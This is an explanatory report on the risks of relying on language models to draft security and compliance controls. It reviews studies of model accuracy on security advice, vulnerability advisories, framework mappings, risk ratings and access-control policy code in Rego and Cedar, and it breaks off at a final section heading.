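# Risks of relying on language models to draft security and compliance controls

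## What is a security control, and where do language models enter its drafting?

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to, together with whatever enforces it. A lock on a server room is a control, and so is a rule about who may read a medical record. Organisations write their controls down, partly because customers and auditors ask to see them. Many now use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, for some of this writing. The models produce policy documents, tables that match one standard to another, configuration files and descriptions for auditors.

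Language models write fluent security prose whether or not the content is right. They can produce a plausible but wrong control, which looks correct but is false, incomplete, unenforced or weaker than the requirement it is meant to meet. An organisation that adopts one has false assurance, meaning unfounded confidence that it has met the requirement.

### The life of one control

One example of a security control is the hospital rule "A nurse may read the records of patients assigned to that nurse." Like most controls, it comes from a framework, a published catalogue of requirements or controls. One large framework is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains and practitioners call SP 800-53. It has 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk. NIST issued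 the framework's latest minor update, release 5.2.0, in August 2025.

Other frameworks vary in detail. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security across an organisation, and its companion ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on individual controls. The CIS benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are far more concrete and list recommended settings for particular products, such as a version of Windows or a cloud service. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for businesses that handle card data.

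A hospital that works from SP 800-53 would trace the nurse rule to two entries. In AC-3, NIST (2020) tells organisations to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". AC-6 covers least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their tasks need. Neither entry mentions nurses, and throughout the catalogue NIST leaves blanks for each organisation to fill, some of them important. For example, one extension of AC-3 covers withdrawing access when a person's circumstances change, but the organisation decides the timing. The hospital has to decide whether a nurse loses access at the end of a shift, when the patient moves ward, or only the next time somebody opens the record.

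The hospital's written policy records those decisions. It contains the sentence about nurses, and it should also define "assigned", name the system that holds the assignments and say who can approve exceptions. Drafting this policy is the most obvious use for a language model. An employee pastes in the text of AC-3 and asks for a hospital access policy. Mapping is another common request. A hospital with policies built on SP 800-53 wants to meet ISO/IEC 27001 as well, and asks the model which existing controls cover which ISO requirements. NIST publishes its own mapping between the two, but cautions users not to assume that linked controls are equivalent, since the matches are not always one-to-one and the analysis behind them can be subjective. A model that produces such a mapping has to make the same judgements.

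A policy document restrains nobody until software enforces it. Policy-as-code is a rule written in a language that a machine enforces, such as Rego or Cedar. In Cedar the nurse rule could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"nurse",
    action == Action::"read",
    resource is PatientRecord
)
when { resource.assignedNurses.contains(principal) };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so the code does not have to list the people it keeps out. The last line contains the hospital's actual restriction, and without it every nurse could read every record. The rule also depends on another system to keep the `assignedNurses` list consistent with the ward's real roster.

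Engineers ask models to turn policy sentences into code of this kind or into cloud service settings. They also ask for tests, such as one that checks that an assigned nurse can open a record. A negative test, which checks that the system refuses a forbidden request, would send the same request from a nurse on another ward.

Someone later has to show that the rule was applied. Evidence for the nurse rule might include access logs, an export of the live configuration and the minutes of a periodic access review, each with a short description of what it demonstrates. Models draft these descriptions too, and can work from the logs or, much less safely, from the policy the logs are meant to confirm. Paperwork has become much easier to produce since NIST warned, in the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), that assessments are "not about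 checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

The auditor's opinion comes last. It can address a control's design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its aim if it worked as written, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work as written over a period of time. A rule that let all hospital staff read all records could operate flawlessly for a year and still fail on design. The nurse rule could pass on design but fail on operation if the roster feed broke in March.

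If an outside company hosts the hospital's records, the hospital will probably ask it for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls. ISO/IEC 27001 leads to a certificate instead, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. A Type I SOC 2 report covers the controls' design at one date, and a Type II report also covers their operation over a period, typically six to twelve months according to *SOC 2 Reports*, a guide by the accounting firm PBMares. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type II report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls were suitable and effective, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results. The company's management is responsible for the description and the assertion, so if it drafts them with a language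 model, the model's text can end up in the report that customers read, and auditors can pass controls that do not work.

### How common the practice is

The 2026 surveys cited below measured AI use in related work, but none counted the controls that a model had drafted. The broadest comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists. In its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation use AI, and 62% reported using it to create written content, a category that includes emails as well as security policies.

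Gartner (2026), a business research company, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar and found that 60% use AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, while only 30% use it for audit testing. People who attend a Gartner webinar may be keener on such tools than other auditors, but the gap between the two figures suggests that auditors use AI mainly for writing. One model could therefore help write a control's description and another could help write the auditor's finding on it.

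Compliance departments appear to be more hesitant. Ethisphere's *The Cobbler's Children* (2026) reports a survey of compliance leaders at 134 mostly large organisations. Of these, 67% reported broad or advanced AI use across their organisation, and 22% reported it within their own function. Another half said their function had some approved uses. Among those who answered a question on barriers, 53% named accuracy or hallucination, the tendency of models to invent things. Among a similar number who answered a question on safeguards, 69% said they expect a person to review AI-generated work before anyone uses it. Ethisphere ran the survey with Ethena, which sells AI agents for compliance work, and describes the results as directional.

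Figures for security teams are higher but cover a wider range of tasks, including threat detection. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, citing a survey by the SANS Institute, a training company. Technology vendors sponsored the survey of 536 practitioners, in which only 27% described their deployment as mature production (SANS Institute, 2026).

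The most specific description of the tasks comes from a vendor, Hyperproof. Its *Top 5 Takeaways from the 2026 IT Risk and Compliance Benchmark Report* puts AI adoption highest in reviewing documentation, merging content across sources, researching requirements and normalising inputs across frameworks. These tasks are close to the policy and mapping work a hospital would do. Together, the surveys make it likely that models draft many controls, but they don't support any particular percentage.

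### The case for using a model

Much of this work is slow and repetitive. When the software company Onspring asked compliance teams what takes up most of their time, evidence collection and documentation drew 25.9% of selections, ahead of risk assessments at 19.8%, according to Smart Industry's *AI has yet to reach full adoption across most GRC teams*. In a survey reported by Compliance Week, about 84% of leaders said AI had made their departments more efficient, though this is their own impression rather than a measurement. The argument for faster drafting is about security as well as money, because a system runs without a control until somebody writes it. For a small hospital with no specialist, the alternative to the model's draft may be no draft at all.

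*Enhancing Security Control Production With Generative AI* (Ling, Ghashami and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was an early attempt to measure the saving. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, to write control specifications in Gherkin, a format that sets out in near-plain English what result a check should return in each situation. For example, a database might be marked compliant if it is encrypted and non-compliant if it isn't. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions, examples of existing controls and background material from public AWS documentation. Supplying a model with relevant source documents, so that it need not rely on memory, is called retrieval.

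Ling and colleagues reported that the time to write a specification fell from two or three days to under a minute. Engineers still had to review the specification, turn it into working code, test that code and deploy it. The researchers said the whole process, from reading the documentation to finishing the review, takes up to a couple of weeks for a single cloud resource.

Their quality check was small. The system handled nine types of control, and engineers scored ten randomly chosen drafts for each of two types, encryption of stored data and logging. Five criteria (S1 to S5) concerned the scenarios in the draft, such as whether the fields they named existed and whether their conclusions were correct. Two more (R1 and R2) concerned whether the rule's name and its description matched what the scenarios checked. The final score combined them:

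score = (S1 + S2 + S3 + S4 + S5) × (R1 + R2) / 2

The maximum score is 5. Drafts scoring above 4 could go to developers with little modification, and those above 2.5 needed slight to moderate revision. The results table gives averages of 3.02 for encryption and 3.05 for logging, while the paper's text gives 3.42 and 3.32 without explaining the difference. On either set of figures, the average draft needed slight to moderate revision, so the paper's conclusion that the output could go to deployment "with minor revisions" is somewhat generous.

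By component, the drafts earned a little over four out of five points for their scenarios, but only 0.72 and 0.75 out of 1 for name and description. They lost about a quarter of the marks for describing the check accurately, and the description is the part that a manager or an auditor is most likely to read. Ling and colleagues did not test any running controls. They also reported no scores for specifications that engineers had written by hand, so the study cannot show whether the model was better or worse than the people it was helping.

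Current models would probably score higher, but people still have to check their output. ISC2 (2026), a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 856 people who already use AI in their security jobs, and 63% said they had spent more time over the past year reviewing or validating its output. For hands-on work, 35% reported spending less time and 32% reported spending more. ISC2 also inferred that 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, because just over a tenth of respondents to a question about accountability said they had not yet met such a case. The figure therefore does not measure how often the errors occur or how serious they are.

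### Four ways a draft can be wrong

A draft may contain a false claim. Suppose the model writes that SP 800-53 requires the hospital to review nurses' access every 90 days. NIST does call for periodic reviews of privileges, in an extension of AC-6, but leaves the frequency to the organisation. The invented number sounds normal. The hospital could follow it for years without harm, but it could also fail an audit for missing a deadline that NIST never set. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by checking the source, and retrieval makes the model less likely to make it.

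Omissions are harder to see because every sentence in the draft may be true. A policy can correctly list which records a nurse may open but omit when that access ends. A nurse who moves to another department in June might then still be able to read the old ward's records in December. To find the gap, a reviewer has to start from the requirement and look for what is missing, which takes longer than reading the draft and approving it.

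Sometimes a control is written correctly but not enforced. The hospital approves the nurse policy, but the records system still gives every nurse access to every patient, or an engineer writes the correct Cedar rule and never loads it into the live system. Reading the policy or the rule won't reveal the problem, so someone has to log in as a nurse from another ward and try to open the record.

Finally, a control can be accurate, complete and enforced, and still not fit the organisation. For example, if a patient's heart stops and the first nurse to reach the bed is not on that patient's access list, a system that follows the rule exactly will not show the nurse the patient's allergies. For situations such as a threat to human life, NIST provides an optional extension of AC-3 that allows an override and leaves an audit record. Each organisation has to define who may use the override and under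 what conditions. A model can draft a typical answer, but the draft will not reflect how this hospital covers its night shifts unless someone has written that down and supplied it. Retrieval cannot supply what ward staff know but have not written down, so a nurse may be a better reviewer of this part of the draft than a security engineer.

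## How accurate is the security and compliance guidance that models write?

Researchers have measured false claims and omissions by marking models' text against answer keys. They have done this for advice to computer users, framework clauses and mappings between frameworks, and they have compared models' risk ratings with people's. Scores range from 0% to almost 99%, depending on the model, the task and what the markers counted as correct. These studies all concern prose, and code and configuration need other tests because a rule can read correctly and still behave wrongly when it runs.

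### Tests of earlier models

For *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), Chen, Arunasalam and Celik collected 122 popular misconceptions about security and privacy from the research literature. In March 2023, they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and Google's Bard whether each one was true. On a single attempt, the models wrongly supported 21.3% of the misconceptions on average. The error rate rose to 32.6% when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions.

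Both models' error rates on law and regulation exceeded 40% in almost every experiment. That category had only 14 items, but it is the closest to compliance work. One item was the misconception that a company relying on consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, always needs *explicit* consent. The law requires it only in certain cases, such as for health data. A company that copied the mistake into its policy would promise more than the law requires, and an auditor could hold it to that promise.

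Chen and colleagues also asked the models for their sources, and 67.7% of ChatGPT's links and 21.2% of Bard's were invalid. About a quarter of the working links for wrong answers led to pages that contradicted the answer.

Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, asked models open questions such as "What makes for a secure password?", most of them taken from the help pages of government agencies, security vendors and banks. Five security researchers rated 1,244 answers by hand. GPT-4 wrote 900 of these, and Llama 3 and Gemini wrote the rest. Because Llama 3 and Gemini were given only 172 questions, all of which GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, the results cannot be used to rank the three models.

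GPT-4's answers were fully accurate 73% of the time and thorough 68% of the time. Only 415 of the 900 answers were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. When a question named a product, platform or company, 44% of GPT-4's answers were accurate, thorough and relevant, compared with 60% for other questions. Across the three models, the raters recorded 169 cases of wrong or incomplete instructions for using software. For example, Gemini sent Safari users to a "Preferences" menu item that the browser no longer had. GPT-4 supplied email addresses in six answers, and none of them worked, which would be a serious fault in an incident response plan.

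All three models also gave outdated advice on passwords. They recommended mixing character types and changing passwords regularly, which NIST's guidelines no longer support. An organisation could easily put this advice into a password policy, and a reviewer trained when the advice was standard might well approve it. Prakash and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too much marketing material and too little recent research, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

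### Advisories for vulnerabilities that do not exist

Security documents often cite publicly disclosed software flaws by their Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers, such as CVE-2016-3722. An advisory describes the flaw and the products it affects. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real identifiers and 100 made-up ones, which they had checked against the US vulnerability database. They asked it for each flaw's title, affected product, severity and description. They ran the tests between April and June 2024 and did not specify the version of ChatGPT.

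ChatGPT wrote a believable advisory for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the invented ones. The researchers compared its descriptions of the 100 real identifiers with the published ones and judged 95 totally different, three quite different and two somewhat different. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT whether the invented identifiers were real or fake, and it flagged none as fake.

The test made some failure likely because ChatGPT had to answer from memory. When writing an advisory, it also had to return the labelled fields "without other text", which left little room to flag an unfamiliar number. A single evaluator did all the labelling. When the researchers reversed the task and gave ChatGPT the text of a real advisory, it named the correct identifier 94 times out of 100. It seems to have learned much of the catalogue but could not reliably produce the right entry from a number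 alone.

A real identifier with the wrong description is more dangerous than an invented identifier. A reviewer can catch an invented one by looking it up, but has to read the official advisory to notice a wrong description. Giving the model the official text helps a good deal. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of rules for detecting network attacks, models rarely invented references when the prompt contained the CVE entry.

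### Advice from newer models

Models have improved since those tests. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions adapted from Reddit posts about problems such as hacked accounts, scams and harassment. Each model answered every question five times. The average score was 82%. GPT 5.0 came first with 87%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with 84%, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4 with 83%, GLM 5.1 with 82% and DeepSeek 3.2 with 80%. Most of the team works at Google, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. Its scores on matters of fact correlated at 0.96 with those of human experts.

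An 82% score measures the points earned under a marking scheme, not the share of answers that were right. Experts wrote a scheme for each question, with points for including required content and for avoiding false or harmful statements. One question is about Tor, a network that hides what its users do online, and asks how its bridges, which are entry points that Tor doesn't list publicly, can hide anything if a government could find them too. The scheme offers 21 points for facts, eight of them for avoiding two false statements, so a blank page would score 38%. An answer that made every required point but also falsely claimed that governments can easily block all bridge connections would lose three points and still score 86%.

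About one in ten answers scored below 65%, and some of these were harmful. GPT 5.0 scored below 65% on 156 of its 2,250 answers (7%), and Qwen 3 did so on 800 (36%). Newer versions were not much better than older ones, except for Qwen, which gained 16 points. Scores in the other model families changed by between −3 and +2 points.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, obtained higher figures with more recent models. They took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and submitted each one ten times to GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3 and Llama 4. GPT 5.5 gave "good enough" responses to 98% of the requests and Llama 4 to 47%. The three commercial models could search the web, which may explain part of their lead.

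The 98% and HelpBench's 82% are not comparable. Kim and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which a model did well enough, while Meiklejohn and colleagues averaged the share of points earned, and an answer can be good enough despite losing a fifth of its points. Kim and colleagues used three of the tested models to mark the answers. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave its own answers the highest average score, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores to reduce this bias.

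Repeating a question sometimes produced a different answer. Even when a commercial model's answers to a prompt were good on average, some contradicted others or differed in detail. Two departments of one company could ask about the same requirement and write conflicting controls. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but also the worst, so getting the same answer ten times is weak evidence that it is right.

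These questions came from individuals, and the answers to most of them are probably on the web. Designing a control for a particular organisation is harder. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, on tasks of increasing difficulty. The models were good at recalling facts and identifying basic vulnerabilities but much weaker at evaluating whole systems and designing new ones. They also repeated the same misunderstandings, which suggests that asking again will not fix some errors.

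### Naming the right clause

The closest published test to the hospital's mapping work is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026). It tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93 security risks that an expert at Stratsys, a Swedish compliance software company, had identified. For each risk, the model had to name the matching control in ISO/IEC 27002 and the matching clause in guidance on the NIS2 directive from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The model then graded how well the organisation's existing measures covered the clause and drafted improvements where it found a gap.

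Each model did the task once from memory and once with retrieval. For retrieval, a search engine picked the five clauses that best matched the risk, and the model chose among them. The table shows how often each model named the exact clause in the expert's answer key.

| Task | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO clause, from memory | 43.0% | 86.0% |
| ISO clause, with retrieval | 79.6% | 84.9% |
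| ENISA clause, from memory | 0% | 0% |
| ENISA clause, with retrieval | 33.3% | 35.5% |

On the ISO clauses, retrieval cut the gap between the models from 43 percentage points to 5.3. It nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score but barely changed Claude's, which fell by one risk out of 93, evidently because Claude had already learned the ISO standard well. Neither model had learned ENISA's guidance, published in June 2025, and Mariyanayagam infers that it was missing from their training data. An organisation that has to comply with a new regulation faces the same gap in training data, and it may not realise that a model that handled ISO well is unreliable on the new rules.

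Retrieving clauses from the official document improved the ENISA results, but about two thirds of the answers were still wrong. The search engine's five suggestions included the right clause for only 63.4% of the risks, compared with 95.7% for ISO. When the right ENISA clause was on the list, the models chose it a little over half the time.

When GPT-5.1 worked from memory, it named the wrong control from the correct family for 39.8% of the risks. One of the thesis's measures gave these answers half credit, but the families are large. The thesis's own example of such a near miss is A.8.24 in place of A.8.25. In the ISO standard, A.8.24 is about cryptography and A.8.25 is about secure software development, so an auditor who looked up the citation would find the wrong subject.

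The models' stated confidence was only a limited guide to their errors. When asked to rate their certainty about each choice from 1 to 10, they gave a median rating of 9 in all four configurations, including GPT-5.1 working from memory, which chose the wrong ISO clause more often than the right one. GPT-5.1 tended to give higher ratings when it was right, but the correlation was modest (0.35 from memory and 0.51 with retrieval).

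In the thesis, GPT-5.1 with retrieval graded existing measures as "not covered", "partially covered" or "covered". Its accuracy was 98.9% under "relaxed" marking, which accepts a neighbouring grade, and 65.6% under strict marking. The test used 31 risks with no measures, 31 with partial measures and 31 with full measures. GPT-5.1 graded every risk without measures as "not covered" and 61 of the other 62 as "partially covered". It never used the grade "covered". A spreadsheet formula that graded blank fields as "not covered" and all others as "partially covered" would have scored slightly higher, with 100% under relaxed marking and 66.7% under strict.

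This bias is on the safe side, because the model reported gaps that did not exist and missed almost no real ones. But a compliance team mainly needs help telling partial controls from complete ones, and the model did not provide it.

A second expert rated a sample of the improvements that the models drafted. For ISO, the median quality rating was 5 out of 5 both with and without retrieval, although 32 of the 120 outputs in the sample named the wrong ISO clause. The advice could evidently be sensible even when it cited the wrong clause, which makes the error harder to spot. The results come from one run per configuration and an answer key that one expert wrote.

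### Rating risk

Organisations use risk ratings to decide which controls to write first and which to leave out. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) compared the ratings of 50 professionals with those of five language models. All of them assessed the same fictional supplier, which had answered 18 security questions, each covering one of the CIS Critical Security Controls, a list of broad practices from the organisation that publishes the CIS benchmarks. The supplier's answers were mostly reassuring, with a few weaknesses. For example, it had listed about 85% of its software and updated the list by hand.

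On a scale from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk), the people gave an average rating of 3.60 and the models 1.94. ChatGPT 5 gave the highest average rating of the models, 2.92, followed by Llama 4 Scout at 1.87, Claude Opus 4.1 at 1.73, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.69 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 1.50. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the people's, so both groups ranked the 18 answers in a broadly similar order.

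A model that ranks answers in a similar order to people can help decide what to look at first, but many organisations act on a threshold. Suppose a company follows up every answer rated 3 or more. It would follow up 17 of the 18 answers using the people's average ratings, but two using Claude Opus 4.1's.

Pinto and colleagues found that the models gave lower risk ratings than the 50 people in their study. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the models systematically underestimate risk, because a fictional supplier has no true level of risk to compare the ratings against. The people's ratings also varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap between the people and the models. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security, and most of the others had general technology jobs.

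Senior staff and specialists also gave higher ratings than less senior staff, with an average of 3.87 compared with 3.12. The paper's text describes the models' ratings as significantly lower than the less senior group's in every case, but its results table shows no significant difference for ChatGPT 5. One possible explanation for the overall pattern, which the study did not test, is that experienced people distrust what suppliers say about themselves, while the models treated the answers as true.

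### Why a headline accuracy can mislead

Accuracy is especially misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose experts classify 200 security controls, 170 as preventing attacks and 30 as detecting them. A model classifies the same controls and also labels 170 as prevention and 30 as detection. It agrees with the experts on 155 of the prevention controls and 15 of the detection controls.

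| | Model: A | Model: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: A | 155 | 15 | 170 |
| Experts: B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The model and the experts agree on 170 of the 200 controls, so its accuracy is 85%. But someone who labelled every control A without reading it would also score 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

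κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The experts and the model each use label A for 85% of the controls. If they assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would choose A for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the controls and both would choose B for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Adding these gives p_e = 0.745, and so:

κ = (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.105 / 0.255 ≈ 0.41

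A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Labelling everything A would score exactly 0, so the model did better than that, but it still got half of category B wrong. A hospital that used this mapping to check whether it could detect intruders would overlook 15 of its 30 detection controls and count 15 others that detect nothing, so its total would still be 30.

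Voicu (2026) gives the same warning with almost the same figures in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Voicu describes a model with 85% accuracy and a kappa of 0.4 as "barely better than a weighted coin flip", which is a little harsh. A coin weighted to land on A 85% of the time would agree with the experts on 74.5% of the controls, and the model is about two fifths of the way from there to perfect agreement.

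Kappa can also make results look better than they are. The spreadsheet formula that only checks for a blank field would have a kappa of 0.50 on the 93 risks in Mariyanayagam's thesis. The thesis reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 between its second expert and the automated marking of ISO clauses, but the expert judged whether the model's clause matched the answer key. The agreement therefore confirms that the marking was done correctly and offers little evidence that the key was right. A full table of results for each category, like the one above, is more useful than any single number.

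### Five tests for a control mapping

Most mappings between frameworks have no official answers to check against. Voicu therefore borrows five tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring things like intelligence and personality, where researchers have long had the same problem. In a demonstration, a language model that Voicu does not name classified 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives. The model used FAIR-CAM, a scheme that sorts controls by function, such as preventing a loss, correcting a faulty control or supporting decisions.

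Classifying controls under FAIR-CAM is harder than matching keywords. For example, a policy on securing the systems that train an AI model belongs under decision support because its function is to set expectations, even though it sounds like prevention.

In one test, the model agreed closely with a human expert, with a kappa of 0.847. Voicu also reports 0.924 on a multi-rater version of kappa, but three of the four raters were runs of the same model, so that figure partly measures how well the model agreed with itself. Voicu sensibly proposes using the level of agreement among experts as the benchmark for a model. If three analysts only reach 0.65 among themselves, it makes little sense to demand 0.90 from a model. But the demonstration had only one human expert, so Voicu could not make that comparison.

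Another test checks whether the mapping follows the scheme's rules, such as which subcategories belong to which category. The model broke none of 82 rules. An ordinary program can run this check on every control with little computation. It would catch an invented category that a reader might miss, but it cannot detect a control assigned to the wrong existing category.

Voicu then compared the model's choices with a mapping built from published tables, which link the AI Controls Matrix to the CIS Controls and the CIS Controls to FAIR-CAM. Only 11 of the 20 controls had such a link. The model's choices matched the mapping on seven of them, for a kappa of 0.463, which Voicu counts as a failure. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to differences in how the published tables interpret the same control, so they may not all be errors by the model. NIST warns of similar subjectivity in its own mapping.

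The model did worst on minimal pairs, which are pairs of descriptions with nearly the same wording but different functions. For example, one might describe monitoring for attacks on an AI system and the other blocking them. The model distinguished only three of eight pairs. Such errors could be serious, because an organisation whose monitoring is mapped as prevention may believe it can stop attacks that it can only detect.

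In the last test, Voicu reworded controls without changing their meaning, and the model kept the same classification 79% of the time (confidence interval 67% to 92%). The model detected every change that should have altered the classification. However, the published example of such a change replaces most of the sentence, so it is probably easier to detect than a change to a single detail.

All these samples are very small. With three successes out of eight, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 9% to 76%, and with seven out of 11, it is about 31% to 89%. The demonstration shows that a mapping can agree well with an expert and still fail on fine distinctions, but it doesn't establish how often models produce such mappings.

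Voicu recommends having a qualified analyst independently classify a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls and comparing the results with the model's. The sample has to include every category. In the example of 200 controls, a random sample of 20 would contain only about three from category B, too few to reveal that the model gets half of them wrong.

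## What goes wrong when a model turns a rule into configuration or policy code?

Models now write policy code that almost always runs, but in the hardest recent test, only about a third of it fully matched the written requirement. Reviewers have to work out what a machine will do with the code, and one missing line can expose every record in a hospital.

### The nurse rule in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that other software consults before it allows an action. A faulty version of the nurse rule could look like this:

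```
package hospital.records

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.user.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
}
```

The `package` line names the policy so that the records system can query it. When somebody tries to open a record, the records system sends OPA a description of the request, which Rego calls `input`. The `default` line sets the answer to "no". The `allow if` line starts a rule that changes the answer to "yes" when every condition between the braces is true. The three conditions check that the user is a nurse, that the request is to read something, and that the thing requested is a patient record. No condition checks which patient the record belongs to, so any nurse can read any patient's record.

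The correct version has one more condition:

```
package hospital.records

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.user.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
    input.user.id in input.resource.assigned_nurses
}
```

The keyword `in` checks whether the user's ID is on the list of nurses assigned to that patient. If the records system fails to send the list, the condition cannot be true and OPA refuses the request.

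Both versions are valid Rego and let an assigned nurse open the record. They give different results only when a nurse from another ward tries to open it, so a test or formal analysis must cover that request to expose the fault.

### Four faults that a compiler misses

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes four faults in model-written Rego that a compiler misses because it checks only that the code is well formed.

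One error is a dropped condition, where a qualifier such as "when assigned" or "for their team" is missing from the code. Another is an over-broad subject, where a rule about a particular person is applied to everyone with the same job. For example, a model turns "the assigned nurse" into a check that the user's role is "nurse". In the hospital's rule, the same missing line is an example of both errors.

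A model can create an implicit allow path by leaving out `default allow := false`. If no rule applies, OPA then returns no result instead of `false`. This has no effect if the records system opens a record only when it receives `true`, but if the system blocks a record only when it receives `false`, every request that the policy does not cover gets through.

The last fault is a missing deny rule. Given a prohibition such as "nurses may not change prescriptions", a model may write only `default allow := false`. If the prohibition is the whole policy, OPA still refuses the nurse's request, just as it would with a deny rule, because no rule sets `allow` to true. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore overstate the problem when they say such a policy "enforces nothing".

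The missing rule matters once another rule grants access. Suppose the hospital also decides that nurses may not read the records of their own relatives. The nurse rule above would let a nurse read her brother's record if the ward had assigned her to him, so the policy now needs a deny rule:

```
deny if {
    input.user.id in input.resource.relatives
}
```

Even this deny rule does nothing by itself, because Rego attaches no special meaning to the word `deny`. An engineer also has to add the line `not deny` to the allow rule or program the records system to check both answers. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` automatically. The deny rule also handles missing data less safely. If the records system fails to send the list of relatives, the deny rule does not apply and the nurse gets access. A reviewer who only checks that a deny rule is present could miss both problems.

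### How often direct prompting fails

To measure these faults, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy took 372 access control statements from an existing research dataset. Each statement named a subject, an action and a resource. They turned the statements into Rego in two ways, using the same model for both. They say the model was Claude but don't give its version.

The direct method used one prompt, which required valid Rego that refused requests by default and kept the meaning of the original. The alternative, a staged pipeline, first extracted the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each statement and checked them against a list of the organisation's terms. The model then wrote the code. The pipeline returned any errors from the compiler and a style checker to the model for up to three rounds of correction. It also searched the statement for words such as "their own" or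 "pending" and flagged the code if it had no matching condition.

A policy counted as fully correct if it compiled, met the style rules, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

| | Direct prompt | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Fully correct, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Fully correct, out of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
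| Deny rule present | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition present | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition present | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The first two rows mostly measure whether the model produced any code. The direct prompt produced 57 correct policies and the pipeline produced 187, a difference of 130. Of those 130 additional policies, 117 came from statements for which the direct prompt had produced no usable code, and only 13 came from better code for statements where it had. The paper attributes the missing code to complex or ambiguous statements but does not describe what Claude returned instead. A missing policy does less harm than a wrong one, because an engineer will notice there is nothing to install.

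The pipeline also rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset's labels supplied all three.

The last three rows bear most directly on security. The paper's abstract gives them as percentages, such as correct deny rules for 37.5% of policies with direct prompting and 87.5% with the pipeline, but there were only eight policies, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points. The perfect scores for ownership and status conditions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers scored the code on whether it contained those conditions, and the pipeline had already searched for them and asked the model to add any that were missing.

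The tests for correctness have a similar weakness, because the pipeline generated them from the same extracted parts as the code. If the extraction step missed the word "assigned" in the nurse rule, the code would lack the condition and the tests probably would too. The test of a forbidden request might then use a request from a receptionist, which the faulty code would also refuse. The pipeline also adjusted its test of a permitted request to satisfy the conditions in the finished code, so the test could miss a condition that should not be there. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to generate policies and tests separately. The 90.9% is the share of policies that passed the current tests, and the share that matched the original statements could be lower.

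### Newer models and harder requirements

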